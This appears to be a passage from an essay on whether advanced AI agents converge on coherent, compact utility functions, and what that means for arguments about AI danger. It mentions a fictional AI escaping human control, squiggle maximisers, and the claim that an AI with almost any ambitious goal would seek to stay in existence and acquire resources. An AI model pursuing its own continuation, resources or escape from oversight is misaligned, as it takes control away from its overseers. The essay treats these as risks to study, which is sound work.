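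A commenter pointed out that "coherent" could mean two things here. It could mean having a simple, narrow utility function, which we shouldn't expect of models trained to predict all kinds of text, because their training objective is so broad. It could also mean only that a model's behaviour in one context doesn't interfere with its behaviour in another, and such models may already be quite coherent in that sense. The commenter thought that further training by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results, would probably narrow its goals. That would be evidence for step 4, but the narrow reward would have caused the change, not the model's capability.

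Another commenter thought that agents would gradually remove the conflicts they care most about but wouldn't want to become utility maximisers in every respect, because that would mean changing themselves in ways their present preferences oppose. DragonGod makes the point by asking whether you would take a pill that turned you into an expected utility maximiser with one simple goal. Most people would probably refuse, which would be an example of conservatism.

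People who refuse the pill might still build a maximiser, either by mistake or because they think it will be useful. DragonGod replied that nobody knows how to design a competent maximiser, since developers produce intelligent systems by searching for parameters that work and don't write the goals in by hand. A critic answered that people or future AIs could learn how, for example by putting a capable mind inside a loop that scores plans and carries out the best one. This seems possible in principle, but compact utility functions would then result from designers' choices, and designers could also choose long ones.

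Some people argue that developers will avoid maximisers and prefer AIs that follow rules or care about a limited task, such as writing good code. One reason they give is that nobody trusts an AI to calculate correctly the best outcome for the whole world. They allow that developers' preference may weaken as AIs approach superintelligence.

### What arguments about danger lose and keep

Without step 4, the first three steps still support a weaker prediction. Agents that can notice and correct waste will tend to waste less of what they care about, and so pursue their existing goals more effectively. They will probably also resolve frequent conflicts between their values, sometimes by adopting a simpler principle and sometimes by adding another exception. Both changes could make a dangerous agent more dangerous, whether or not its goals can be described compactly.

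Many warnings about advanced AI don't mention how long a description its goals would need. *The Problem*, which calls for an aggressive policy response, says that building artificial superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous, and wrong goals can take a long description. Yudkowsky makes the same point about squiggles, which could just as well be giant mechanical clocks. His argument requires that the things the AI makes have no value, even to someone with very broad sympathies. The danger also doesn't depend on the AI having a single goal. Ngo says the argument about squiggles works equally well for an AI with many goals, as long as some of them have the right form.

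Defenders of these warnings don't always assume coherence either. In a 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe a fictional AI called Sable that escapes human control. A sceptic objected that a very capable system need not relentlessly pursue a unified goal of its own. A defender replied that nobody had said "coherent", and that an AI like Sable would start as a hodge-podge of impulses with no overall goal, much like a person.

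A long goal can even have the same result as a short one. Suppose an AI cares about 1,000 things, including human welfare, and its utility is

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀,

where xᵢ is the amount of material it devotes to the i-th thing and wᵢ is a fixed weight. If the weights are arbitrary, this goal takes thousands of bits to describe. But the AI does best by devoting all its material to the one thing with the highest weight. Unless that happens to be human welfare, people get nothing, just as they would from a squiggle maximiser.

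Now suppose each amount has diminishing returns, so that the AI maximises w₁√x₁ + … + w₁₀₀₀√x₁₀₀₀. It does best by dividing the material in proportion to the squares of the weights. If all the weights are equal, human welfare gets a thousandth of everything, which could be an enormous amount. The two goals are about equally long and both are coherent, so the different outcomes come from how much the AI values more of something it already has. Even the second outcome is reassuring only if "human welfare" in the AI's world-model means something that people would recognise.

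The possibility of long goals does more to weaken arguments that depend on a particular picture of the future. If goals can be long, there is less reason to expect that an AI would be completely indifferent to people, since a long list has more room for something people value, or that an observer could learn an AI's goal and deduce what it will do. An observer can still use Bostrom's third method to predict that an AI with almost any ambitious goal will try to stay in existence and acquire resources. Testing whether a goal is safe would be harder if the goal is long, because one harmful item could go unnoticed among thousands of harmless ones.
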